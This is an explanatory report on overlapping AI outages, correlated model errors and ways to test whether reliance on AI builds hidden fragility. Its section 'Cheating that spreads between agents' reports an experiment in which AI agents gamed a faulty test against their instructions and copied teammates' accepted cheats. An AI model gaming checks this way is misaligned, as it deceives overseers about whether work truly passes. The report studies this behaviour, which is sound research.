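| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error, fixed by 8:17 |

*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) counts 93 minutes when all three services had problems at once. The worst period may have been shorter, since OpenAI had its fix in place after 34 minutes. However, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI later logged a second period of errors.

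At about eight o'clock, Downdetector had more than 35,000 American reports about ChatGPT, 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok, according to Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*. These figures count complaints; nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost access. But by 8:49 every Claude model except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered, and Google had reported no outage of Gemini, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*. The Slovenian computer magazine Monitor remarked in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped.

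The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported in June that Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from Musk's SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners". The two companies announced their problems seven minutes apart. If Grok failed once a week at a random moment, the chance of a failure starting within seven minutes of Claude's would be about 1 in 700. But Anthropic has not said whether its problem came from the Memphis data centre.

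ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and nothing published connects its routing error to the other two failures. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose networks carry much of the internet's traffic, reported no outages that day. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' figures for the previous 90 days: ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent. If outages last two hours and occur at random, outages of the two services should overlap about once in five years. If all outages fall in the same 50 working hours of the week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, an overlap should happen about once every year and a half.

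Users fleeing one service could also have overloaded the next. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* considers this possible but unproven. Outside monitors recorded failed requests to Gemini between about 7:45 and 8:15, almost exactly the period of OpenAI's routing error. A rush of ChatGPT users to Gemini would produce that pattern, but so would a fault in a component that both services use, and Google confirmed no incident. The evidence is slightly better from June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and the AI search service Perplexity went over capacity. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed Perplexity's overload to a surge in requests.

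### Faults underneath the AI

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 had a single known cause. Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors and filter out unwanted automated traffic. According to the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to a database's permissions made the database list some entries more than once, which doubled the size of a file that the filter uses. Cloudflare's systems sent the larger file to every machine in the network, and the software on those machines crashed because the file exceeded its size limit.

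ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that visitors could still reach Cloudflare's machines, which then returned errors instead of web pages. People could not use ChatGPT, X and Spotify, among other services, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took almost six. As with the CrowdStrike update, a company had sent one bad file everywhere at once. Nothing was wrong with the AI models themselves, so a firm that chose suppliers by comparing only their models would have missed the dependence on Cloudflare.

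A firm that buys from two suppliers can still lose both to the same fault. In June 2025 a defective update disabled many of Google Cloud's services for about three hours. Several of Cloudflare's services then failed too, because they stored data with an outside supplier that failed when Google did. Tauschek concludes that a second AI provider gives real protection only if it fails independently of the first, and customers often cannot find out whether it does.

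### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models can also make the same mistakes while every service is running normally. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

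Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the estimates imply that two models from different companies agree 60 per cent of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation above average. On the larger leaderboard, agreement rose only from about 40 to 45 per cent, and sharing a maker or underlying design mattered more.

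This matters for the claim that better AI fails less often but more damagingly. If progress first removes the errors peculiar to each model, the remaining errors will be rarer and more widely shared. But faulty tests could explain part of the pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed, and found cases where nearly all the models chose the same answer because the question was faulty. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key will make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

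The models in these two studies are now old, but newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, because it counted the weakest and strongest models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though with 15 attempts at each multiple-choice question, some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses.

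These results bear directly on the habit of asking a second AI to check the first. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 25 questions and, with three wrong options per question, will give the same wrong answer on about 8. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 87 per cent of those, about 218 wrong answers will pass the check. The "half" is invented, because the rate at which models agree when both are wrong does not tell us how often both are wrong, which matters just as much.

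When many decisions rely on similar AI judgements, they can do harm even if no single answer looks wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked people at random, all 20 would turn down only about 0.3 per cent of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, all 20 turned down about 20 per cent. If they all used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But a good applicant whom the models all underrate will be turned down repeatedly, and no employer will notice a problem.

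### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in the leaderboard studies never saw one another's answers, but AI agents that work in teams do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether bad behaviour passes between such agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that gamed it, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

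Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent cheated after seeing in the team's shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 per cent) went on to cheat.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Of the remaining 191, 11 per cent cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30 per cent three rounds later. The planted agent had only six neighbours, so most of the roughly 21 agents who cheated in that first round must have started on their own or copied another agent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and those without one 2 per cent.

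Each cheat made others more likely, so this failure resembles Minsky's boom more than his crash. In the boom, lenders cut their safety margins after watching bolder firms prosper. Similarly, Vaid's agents were most likely to break a rule after seeing someone else's violation pass inspection.

Several things stopped or slowed the spread. Warnings from the honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. No agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem when they stayed in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had seen no cheat.

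The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A mix of models might therefore limit the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one broken test that no honest solution could pass. Agents may have less reason to copy a cheat on tasks where honest work can succeed.

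### What users can fall back on

A rival provider is the easiest substitute, and a better one than the events of 3 September suggest. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) calls the plan of switching from ChatGPT to Claude useless that day, and for 93 minutes it was. But at 99.64 per cent availability, ChatGPT is down for about 32 hours a year. If Claude failed independently, a firm able to use either would be without both for only about 11 minutes a year. Even with a joint outage like 3 September's every year, the total would be under two hours, so the second provider would remove about 95 per cent of the lost time.

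That assumes the firm can switch at once. Ticong points out that software built for one provider's service will not work with another's unless someone has set this up beforehand, and suggests testing the setup by temporarily removing the main model. Improvised substitutes also carry risks. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for firms to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services.

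Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep working when a provider's data centre fails. They offer less protection against errors of judgement. The 349 models on Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard were open-weight and still shared many mistakes. Users can switch to an older version from the same provider when a new model has a fault, but the older version often runs on the same equipment. On 3 September the older Opus 4.8 was one of the last two Claude models to recover.

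People are the substitute least likely to repeat a model's mistakes, provided they did not learn the work from the model. But human capacity is also the slowest to expand. A provider with spare machines can take on thousands of new customers in an hour, while there would still be only 50 contractors in the opening example.

### Whether any failure has fed on itself

An outage at one AI service could spread by overloading others. Suppose three services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 140. If one fails and its users split equally between the other two, each of those receives 150. Both will go down too if overload makes them crash, but if they turn away the extra 10 requests, they can keep serving 140 each and the outage won't spread. Automatic retries increase the load, since a program that repeats every failed request three times can turn 100 requests into 400. Tauschek recommends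 limits on retries and queues for unfinished work for this reason.

A similar failure happened inside Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025, when a defect in its system for directing traffic left one of its main databases unreachable. The fault spread to other Amazon services, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours, partly because backlogs and unstable automatic health checks slowed recovery after the database was back. Amazon later reported "congestive collapse" in one system, where jobs took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another job to the queue. ChatGPT was among the services affected by the outage.

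The Amazon failure did feed on itself, but it began in ordinary cloud software and the feedback stayed within Amazon's systems. Amazon's customers did not worsen one another's position the way indebted funds do when they all sell. The Cloudflare outage was a shared fault that ended once engineers replaced the file. The outages of 3 September look like a shared fault, a coincidence or a mixture of the two, and there is little evidence that users spread them by switching. Vaid's laboratory experiment with networks of AI agents is the only clear case in which the agents' own behaviour made a failure grow. No AI failure in ordinary use has yet been shown to feed on itself as a financial panic does.

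These outages were a mild test, however, because they lasted only hours and most work can wait that long. A firm that loses its AI so briefly has little reason to hire contractors, cancel orders or miss a payment, which are the reactions that would spread its trouble to other firms. Those reactions would become likely only after days, when supply chains of the kind that Elliott and colleagues model begin to run short.

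## What evidence would show that the analogy holds or fails

No AI failure has yet grown into a general crisis, and both sides can cite that fact. Critics of the analogy take it as a sign that AI failures stay contained. Defenders reply that in Minsky's account, a long period of calm comes before the crisis.

Years without a crisis count against the argument, but only slightly. Suppose the argument implies a 5 per cent chance of a crisis each year and the objections imply 1 per cent. The probability of three quiet years in a row is 86 per cent if the argument is right and 97 per cent if the objections are. Someone who started out undecided should therefore lower the argument's chance of being right from 50 per cent to 47. Ten quiet years would lower it only to 40 per cent. A crisis would not settle the dispute either, because a big enough fault could overwhelm careful users too.

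The two sides differ more clearly about what people do during the calm, and researchers can measure that now.

### What each side predicts

| Link in the argument | The argument predicts | Objectors predict | Data needed | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceived risk falls | Users come to think errors are rarer than they are | Small failures keep users' estimates realistic | Users' estimates, set against audited error rates | The AI improves, so lower estimates may be correct |
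| 2. Checking and fallbacks lapse | People catch a smaller share of errors even where checking pays, and firms stop rehearsing | People check less only where it no longer pays | Catch rates for planted errors; dates of fallback drills | Workload and stakes change too |
| 3. Hidden exposure builds up | Work done without AI gets worse, and managers do not know it | Managers know what they depend on and protect it | Surprise tests without AI, set against managers' forecasts | Jobs and staff change |
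| 4. Failure feeds on itself | Users' reactions to a failure cause further failures | Losses end soon after the fault does | Losses at firms whose own AI kept working | One shared fault can look like contagion |

Both sides should commit to such predictions before the data come in, as Anthis and colleagues did before their bidding experiment.

The confounders are hard to remove from ordinary records. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of code changes that AI agents submitted to open-source projects in 2025. They approved 28 per cent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

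Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so better code would produce the same pattern. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and accept that the agents may have improved. Telling habituation from justified trust requires knowing which outputs contain errors.

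### Planting errors at random intervals

Planting errors deliberately is the surest way to know where they are. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners see.

A firm could test the analogy with staff who review invoices drafted by AI. Each round would start with an obvious failure, such as an invoice that the accounting system rejects. The reviewer would then get 1, 5, 20 or 50 invoices that the researchers know to be correct, followed by one with a planted error, such as a discount applied twice. Software would block payment of that invoice. The researchers would pick the number of correct invoices at random, so a change in the AI could not explain a lower catch rate after longer runs. They would also need to rotate the types of error, so that the hardest to catch did not mostly follow long runs.

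This would take far more data than the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which had 11 silent errors that followed a correct task. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 385 planted errors for each length of spell. Two hundred reviewers who each did two rounds of every length would supply 400 for each length, and each reviewer would have to check 168 invoices.

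The researchers could also tell half the reviewers the true error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did something similar with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts for a planted wrong figure. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking every line saved time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error. When 30 per cent of drafts had one but the instructions gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, which was sensible given the stated rate.

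The paper makes no direct claim about people, but its design would work for studying them. If reviewers who know the error rate keep checking while the others start to check less, the problem is what the others believe about the error rate, and better information should help. If checking declines equally in both groups, better information probably won't help.

If reviewers caught as many errors after 50 correct invoices as after one, that would count against the argument. The objection that visible failures keep people careful would be weakened if the catch rate halved within 20 correct invoices, at least for people who usually see no more than one failure in every 20 outputs. Programmers who push back on nearly half of an agent's responses rarely accept 20 in a row, so the same result would matter less for them.

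*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes something close to this test. Banks would have to prove that the people who approve an agent's actions really review them. The evidence would include how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It could also include "habituation testing", in which the bank occasionally slips in a harmless but seriously wrong proposal, blocks it before it takes effect, and records whether the reviewer caught it. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

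Habituation testing would give banks a real catch rate, which few organisations now have. It would not show how fast vigilance fades unless banks also varied the intervals between tests at random. Reviewers who know about the planted errors will probably look harder. That helps the bank, but it makes the results a poor guide to firms that do no testing. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. A reviewer afraid of punishment might score very well by rejecting anything doubtful.

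Testing agents one at a time can also miss a fault that many agents share. At the American bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a single platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that a fault in such a platform could appear in every agent at once without showing up in any agent's own record, and they propose assessing the platform separately.

### Taking the AI away without warning

Most withdrawal experiments have tested people once or twice after they lost the AI. Researchers have to test the same people several times to find out whether ability keeps falling.

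The best place to test the analogy is a department that is about to adopt AI. Staff would first do a set of tasks without AI, to give a baseline, and agree to later tests without knowing the dates. Over the next 18 months, the firm would take the AI away from randomly chosen people for a day at a time and give them tasks as hard as the first set, copied from finished jobs so that mistakes harm nobody. Judges would grade the work without knowing who did it or when. The time limit would be generous, so that slow work isn't mistaken for lost skill.

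Because each test also gives a little practice, one group should take it every month and another only at months 6, 12 and 18. A third group could keep doing a fifth of its ordinary work by hand, to show whether that prevents the loss of skill. Comparing these groups with a similar department that has not yet adopted AI would reveal changes unrelated to AI.

The invented scores below show why the number of tests matters.

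| Type of loss | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 100 | 90 | 83 | 79 |
| Compounding, like a debt | 100 | 97 | 91 | 79 |

A single test at month 18 could not distinguish the first group, whose skill is levelling off, from the second, whose skill is falling faster and faster. To measure recovery, some people would then work without AI for a month and take a test at the end of each week. Managers should forecast every result beforehand, because the argument is that the loss is hidden as well as large.

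The comparison with debt would be weaker if scores levelled off near the baseline and returned to it within a week or two of manual work. It would also be weaker if managers correctly predicted a small loss, because that loss would not be hidden. An accelerating fall that managers had not foreseen would count against the view that firms know what they depend on and protect it. This test has to start soon, because firms that adopted AI years ago may have no record of how well their staff worked before.

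Meng calls for "mandatory unaided-performance audits", with professional exams taken without AI and stress tests of work that depends on it, but does not design them. An exam on a known date measures what people can do after revising for it. Passing one exam shows that staff are good enough today, but only repeated tests of equal difficulty would reveal a decline. Meng also suggests requiring a minimum ratio of skill to cognitive debt, like the capital ratios that banks must meet. A regulator would then need to measure the debt, which an auditor could estimate by picking ten recent pieces of someone's AI-assisted work and asking them to redo or correct each one unaided.

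### The same firms in one outage after another

Real outages also cut off access to the AI without warning, and they affect whole firms. If firms are becoming more fragile, each outage should do them more harm than the last one of the same length.

Rising costs are not enough to show this, however. Suppose an insurance office settled 100 claims a day before it had AI.

| Outage | Claims on a normal day with AI | Claims on the day of the outage | Loss |
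|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Second, if staff have lost no skill | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Second, if staff have lost skill | 200 | 70 | 130 |

The loss doubles in the second row only because the AI has become more useful; the staff are as capable as ever. The extra 30 claims in the last row are the disputed part. Even those could reflect a smaller staff rather than a less capable one, so researchers should compare output per person.

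A company that sells accounting or customer-service software could supply daily records for hundreds of firms. Researchers would match outages by length, day of the week and time of day, and follow each firm for two weeks afterwards, since much of the delayed work gets done later. They would also look at firms in the same trade whose AI provider stayed up. If those firms lost output too, because a supplier was late or their own provider was overloaded, the failure had spread. Their losses would then make the outage's effect look smaller when the two groups were compared, so researchers would also need to compare each group's output with its output on ordinary days.

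If output per person held up better in a firm's third outage than in its first, firms would seem to be learning from failure, as the objectors expect. If it fell with every outage and ended below the level before AI, the objectors would have to explain why these firms had not learned from several real failures. Firms could learn something about longer outages by switching off their own AI for a day or two on random dates.

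### Loss per incident and total loss

Testing the first two versions of the claim, that failures become more damaging and that total harm rises, requires loss figures. The average loss per incident, the obvious statistic, can be badly misleading. If small errors cost $1,000 each and large ones $50,000, a better AI that removes most of the small errors and leaves the large ones unchanged will raise the average loss while reducing the total.

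| | Small errors | Large errors | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 900 | 100 | $5,900 | $5.9 million |
| Better AI | 100 | 100 | $25,500 | $5.1 million |

The average loss has more than quadrupled, although no error does more damage than before and the total has fallen.

Insurers or a trade body could avoid this by comparing similar faults from different years, such as a wrong tax rate on 1,000 invoices. For each one they would record how long it took someone to notice, how many firms it affected and what it cost everyone involved, including customers. They would then divide total losses by the amount of work AI did. They would date each loss by when the error occurred and treat recent years as provisional, because silent errors can take years to surface. If AI losses vary in size as much as blackouts do, one disaster could outweigh a decade of small incidents,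 so several years of falling losses would be encouraging but not conclusive.

If the same fault did less damage each year, even the modest claim that failures are becoming more damaging would look wrong. If it did more, and total losses grew faster than the use of AI, it would be hard to argue that societies are absorbing the technology safely. A mixed result is quite possible. If losses from similar faults rose while total losses fell, that would support the claim that failures are becoming more damaging but undermine the claim that total harm is growing.

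California and New York have laws on AI incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, and deaths or injuries caused by a model that has been stolen or has escaped control. An afternoon's outage or a payroll error would not normally qualify.

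These reports may reveal a rare disaster, or a growing number of dangerous near misses. They will contain little about ordinary reliance, because developers must file them, and developers seldom know how a failure affected a customer or whether the customer had a fallback. California will publish only anonymised summaries. The laws also don't require anyone to report how much work AI did without an incident, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from the reports.

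### What firms do after a serious failure

Meng's model implies that people under pressure to keep up their output may respond to a failure by using more AI. The history of the power grid suggests that they will eventually build better protection. Researchers could find out how people respond by enrolling firms before anything goes wrong.

An insurer might ask its clients every quarter how many hours of work they do by hand, when they last rehearsed working without AI, how much AI output goes out unreviewed and how much they spend on AI. It would define a serious failure in advance, perhaps as one that costs more than a week's revenue. Over at least two years, it would compare firms that had such a failure with similar firms that did not. If 2 per cent of firms have one each year, the insurer would see only 10 cases a year among 500 clients and would need 10,000 clients to see 200.

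Spending on AI needs to be classified because some of it buys a fallback, such as a second provider. The insurer should count a purchase as a fallback only if it would still work after the original failure. It should also record who asked for each change, since a precaution required by a regulator isn't evidence that firms learn on their own. The data must include firms that went bankrupt, because counting only the survivors would make firms look more prudent than they were.

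If the affected firms were still rehearsing two years later and still caught more planted errors than the firms that escaped, Meng's account of what follows a crisis would be wrong for them. If they had fewer fallbacks and more unreviewed work than the firms that escaped, the objectors could no longer assume that failure makes firms more cautious. If they took many precautions at first but dropped them within a year, their behavior would fit Minsky's account of bankers.

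### How often financial warnings are false

Regulators might want to use measures like these to build an early-warning system for reliance on AI. Meng suggests tightening the rules when AI use is growing fast, as bank regulators can make banks build up extra capital during a boom. Bank regulators often use the credit-to-GDP gap to help decide when to do this. It measures how far the ratio of private debt to GDP has risen above its long-run trend.

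The gap is one of finance's best warnings. Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, tested it on 39 economies and 33 crises. An alarm counted as correct if a crisis began within three years. The last column of the table shows the share of normal periods in which the alarm was on, which is the product of two of the published figures.

| Alarm goes off when the gap exceeds | Crises caught | Normal periods with a false alarm |
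|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 91% | 44% |
| 6 percentage points | 82% | 27% |
| 10 percentage points | 70% | 15% |

Any threshold will miss some crises or raise some false alarms. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found that a threshold of 9 points caught 80 per cent of 30 crises. Their rule of thumb is that an alarm means about a 50 per cent chance of a crisis.

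The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common crises are. Suppose the alarm is on for 80 per cent of the three years before a crisis and for 21 per cent of normal times. If a crisis comes every 15 years, about half the alarms are correct. If one comes every 100 years, only about one in nine is. A warning system for a rare kind of AI crisis would give mostly false alarms, even if it were as good as the one in finance.

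In June 2017 the gap was above 9 points in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland. None of them had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so all four alarms were false by the researchers' rule. But large Chinese property developers began to default in 2021, and Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed in 2023. Drehmann notes that the rule also counts warnings as errors when they come four or five years early, as in Britain. Germany had an alarm around 2000 but no crisis, although its banks were strained enough to justify precautions.

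How well an index works also depends on what it counts. At the 10-point threshold, a gap based only on bank lending predicted 48 per cent of crises, compared with 70 per cent for a gap based on all lending. In Britain the narrower measure did not show the boom before 2007, because much of the credit came from outside the banks. An index of AI reliance that counted only the tools firms pay for could miss the chatbots that employees use on their own.

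Combining signals makes crises easier to predict. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found a 40 per cent chance of a crisis within three years when credit and asset prices had both risen fast, compared with 7 per cent in normal times. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel (2021), in *When to Lean against the Wind*, are more optimistic and conclude that policymakers can tell dangerous credit booms from harmless ones as they happen, by checking whether house prices are booming and whether banks are lending more relative to their deposits.

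All these researchers could identify warning signs from dozens of past crises. Reliance on AI has produced none, so any danger level for a whole economy would be a guess. Danger levels for single firms would be easier to establish because outages are common. A regulator could check whether firms that catch few planted errors, or have not rehearsed for an outage in the past year, lose more in the next one than firms that do better on both.
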